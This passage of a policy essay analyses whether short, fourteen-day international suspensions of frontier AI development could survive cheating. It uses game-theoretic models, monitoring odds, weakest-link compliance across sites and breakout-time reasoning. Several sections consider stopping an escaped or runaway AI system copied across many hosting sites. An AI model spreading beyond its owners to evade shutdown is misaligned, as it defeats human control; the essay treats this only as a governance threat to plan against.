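Gan notes that the payoff of 3.2 for an unanswered advance does not apply if the scheduled restart comes before the follower has caught up. The figure of 18.9 months therefore cannot be used to estimate how long a short suspension would hold. The model shows that a breach would do limited damage to the leader's position, but without a replacement payoff it cannot show that both sides would comply.

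Monitors seem much less likely to find a secret programme in time when the pause lasts only a fortnight. At the initial rate of 0.0319 findings a month, their chance is about 1.5 percent. To raise it to the 32 percent that deters cheating in the long pause, they would need about 0.83 findings a month, 26 times the initial rate. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country about 22, fifteen times what it gains from cooperating.

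But the gain from cheating is smaller too. Cheating successfully in the long pause is worth 0.7 more than complying. If that gain were proportional to time, fourteen days of cheating would be worth only 0.027 more. A 1.8 percent chance of being caught and falling back to a race would cancel it, and the original monitoring gives a 1.5 percent chance, which is nearly enough. This rough calculation assumes that the other country would start a race over two weeks of cheating.

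That threat may not be credible in an emergency. Gan assumes that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, low enough that the leader would rather restart than let the follower advance alone. In the more dangerous scenario used in the calibration, the chance is 80 percent. The leader's share of control after a race, weighted by the chance of surviving it, is then worth only 0.4, while the added loss from restarting rather than waiting is at least 0.6. The leader would keep waiting, and the follower would know it. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. Governments frightened enough to order a suspension would therefore need another penalty for cheating, such as cutting off a developer's rented computing. The same fear might also make cheating less tempting, since a defector would be doing work it also considered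 dangerous.

### A known last day and repeated renewals

People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. A well-known drawback of a fixed end date is that this reason disappears on the last day. In a fourteen-day suspension, each side might then plan to cheat on day fourteen. If both expect this, neither has much to lose by cheating on day thirteen, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first day.

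This argument is weak for an AI suspension. Cheating on day fourteen gives a developer one extra day of work before everyone else can legally resume. The developers and governments also have to deal with each other afterwards, perhaps in another emergency. A known end date also reassures reluctant participants that they can soon work again. The most likely effect is that some developers restart a few hours early or spend the last days preparing to restart.

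Renewals weaken the last-day effect because nobody knows which day will be the last, but they also make secret work more valuable. If governments keep renewing a fourteen-day suspension, *R* nominally never exceeds fourteen days, but a programme that cheats from the first day keeps its progress at every renewal while its rivals remain stopped. With equal computing and a six-month gap, it would catch up around day 135, during the tenth term. The slower follower in Gan's main example would need about 26 terms to catch up.

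At the original monitoring rate, the chance of finding the faster programme by day 135 would be about 13 percent. Governments deciding on a renewal should ask how far a programme could have advanced since the first day of the suspension, not just how far it could advance in the next fourteen days. Gan does not solve the case of repeated renewals, but suggests that they could make cooperation easier, because each side has more future cooperation to lose, while false alarms could make it harder. It is unknown which effect would be stronger.

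### When every site has to comply

A weakest-link suspension, which fails if any one site cheats, could well fail even though two weeks of cheating gains a site little. Suppose fifty sites could run the system and each independently has a 99 percent chance of complying for fourteen days. The chance that all fifty comply is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.

If a suspension covered 50 sites, each independently 99 percent likely to comply, an average of half a site would break it. That would be 1 percent of the computing if all the sites were the same size. This result would satisfy a government that only wanted to keep rivals level, but one trying to shut down a runaway system would need every site to comply and would have a 39 percent chance of failure. To make full compliance 95 percent likely, each site would have to be about 99.9 percent reliable. If the search for the system covered 500 hosting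 firms, each 99 percent reliable, the chance that all of them complied would be below 1 percent.

Extensions also make full compliance less likely. If the risk at each site stayed the same, one renewal, to 28 days, would reduce the chance from 61 to 37 percent. The risk might fall after the first few days, as operators learned what the order required, or rise as they grew tired of it.

Real sites would not comply or fail independently. If five companies owned ten sites each, and each company had a 99 percent chance of stopping all of its sites, the chance of full compliance would be 95 percent. The concentration of AI computing is therefore an advantage, provided that the system has not spread beyond the large owners. But a shared cause, such as a rumour that a competitor has restarted or a loophole in the order, can also produce many failures at once. The 99 percent figure is invented, and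 no record of past suspensions shows what the right one would be.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies weakest-link reasoning to a long pause. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and holds that such a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". It would therefore move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. This threshold is far lower than most suspensions would need to stop one rival from gaining on another, but a search for running copies of an AI would have to cover clusters at least as small. Nobody could move all these clusters within fourteen days.

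### Whether suspicion would end a freeze

Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a freeze requires each country to give up an advantage today on faith that its rivals are doing the same, so it "fails the moment one suspects defection". Inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a uranium enrichment plant. Amir prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

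*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) shows that the effect of suspicion depends on how serious countries think the danger is. Its model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each can race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The key variable is how bad the countries think losing control of AI would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. The countries end up in one of four situations, depending on that variable and the size of the lead. The last column of the table below follows from the model's logic.

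| Situation | Stable outcome | What suspicion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony: the danger outweighs the prize for both | Both pause | Little, since the danger is reason enough to pause |
| Trust: each would pause if sure of the other | Both pause, or both race | A lot, since fear of being cheated can start a race |
| Subversion: only the frontrunner fears the danger enough | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Little, since the frontrunner would pause anyway |
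| Preemption: each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe | Both race | Nothing, since both would race in any case |

Amir's claim fits the trust case best. In the preemption case, a freeze has no chance even if everyone is perfectly informed. Gan assumes something close to this about countries without monitoring. Roussel and colleagues find that preemption is most likely when rivals are nearly level, as several leading American developers are. A visible emergency would make losing control seem worse and so move countries towards the trust or harmony case. It might not move them equally, because a government that believed the escaped model was another country's problem could stay in the race while the others stopped.

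Even in the trust case, whether a government stays in the freeze depends on how strongly it suspects its rival of cheating. Suppose that it values mutual restraint at 4, advancing alone at 3, a race at 1 and being the only one to stop at 0. It does better by staying as long as it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival is complying. Being cheated does much less harm in a fourteen-day suspension than in a long pause. If being the only one to stop were worth 0.9 instead of 0, the government should stay unless it was more than about 91 percent sure that its rival was cheating. These values are invented, but they show why a short suspension can survive a level of distrust that would end a long pause.

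Another reply is to allow for cheating in advance. Breakout time is how long a country that stopped complying would need to reach the capability everyone fears, whereas catch-up time is how long it would need to match its rival. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set limits meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. An AI agreement could likewise set its limit far enough below the dangerous level that others could detect a cheating country and respond before it reached that level. A government that suspected a breach would then have time to investigate without immediately resuming its own work.

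However, AI progress may accelerate, whereas at a constant rate the second half of a stock of uranium takes as long to enrich as the first. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a cheat starting from an agreed limit halfway to AI that surpasses human scientists would need only about three months to reach that goal. If the limit were set 80 percent of the way there, the cheat would need roughly 23 days. That is only nine days longer than a fourteen-day suspension, and a single renewal would make up the difference.

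The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters considered lengthening breakout time by destroying AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they expect governments to be able to track the chips and check their use. To resolve suspicions quickly, the draft agreement requires a country accused of cheating to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the governing council under the draft agreement calls an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours.

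This timetable would barely fit into a fourteen-day suspension. If a government complained on day five and waited for the explanation, inspectors could arrive on day eleven, provided that the council decided at once. If it complained on day nine, they would arrive on day fifteen, after the suspension had ended. The council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters warn that even with these procedures, suspicion of secret work could bring down the whole framework if countries lack confidence in each other. As a last resort, the framework lets countries sabotage or attack a project that is building superintelligence. That might deter cheating, but governments might be less willing to join if they feared being attacked on a false suspicion.

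Rodriguez and Cox summarise a more optimistic argument in their account of an interview about Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The argument is that about 99 percent of the relevant computing sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That reasoning is strongest while the open projects are still advancing. During a complete stop, even a slow secret project would gain on them, though not by much in two weeks.

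Amir's objection is therefore strong against a long pause near the dangerous level but weak against a single short suspension meant to keep rivals even. It applies differently to a weakest-link suspension, because a government that suspects a site abroad is running the escaped system could not stop that system by resuming its own training. That government has good reason to demand a search and little reason to abandon the freeze. The greater danger is that the two governments spend the fourteen days arguing about access.

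### If AI speeds up AI research

All these calculations would fail if catch-up time shrank from months to weeks. In Gan's equations, AI that helps with AI research does not cause this, at least for a follower that relies on its own research, because the follower gets the same help from its models at each level of capability as the leader got at that level. A rival six months behind with equal computing therefore needs 4.4 months to catch up, however steeply progress accelerates. To catch up in fourteen days, it would need about 120 times the leader's computing. If computing kept doubling every six months while developers complied with a pause, the same rival's catch-up time would fall to fourteen days after about 41 months.

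The assumption that a follower has to use its own, weaker models could easily be wrong. A rival that stole the leader's best model would catch up as soon as it had the model running. A rival that could use the model through a public service would get some of the same help, unless the suspension also covered that service. Even without the leader's model, a developer two weeks behind with equal computing power could draw level within a fourteen-day suspension, whether or not AI was speeding up its research.

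Acceleration has a larger effect on the value of two weeks of work. Gan's equations imply that a developer at full speed makes about 0.6 percent of the progress needed for AI that surpasses human scientists in the first fourteen days of the 18 months, and more than 13 percent in the last fourteen. In one case with equal rivals, Gan treats a secret advance as decisive once it equals the first twelve months of progress. Near the end, a developer would make that much progress in about 38 days, or about 24 days if the whole process took nine months, the shortest median forecast Gan cites.

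A cheat would not gain a decisive lead within fourteen days in either case, but would if the suspension were renewed once in the faster case or twice in the slower one. The argument that short suspensions are safe against cheating is therefore much stronger early in this process than late. If a lead equal to only a few months of early progress were decisive, a cheat might gain it within the first fourteen days. Gan's smooth curve also leaves out sudden discoveries, which could give a cheat a large advantage at any stage.

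Governments could reduce the danger by limiting how developers use their best models. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This rule would slow progress most when the newest models were contributing most to it. For a temporary pause, the project suggests requiring developers to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would rule out frontier training. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a developer might generate training data for later use. Either rule would need auditors who already had access to a developer's internal systems. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures before rapid progress makes them urgent.
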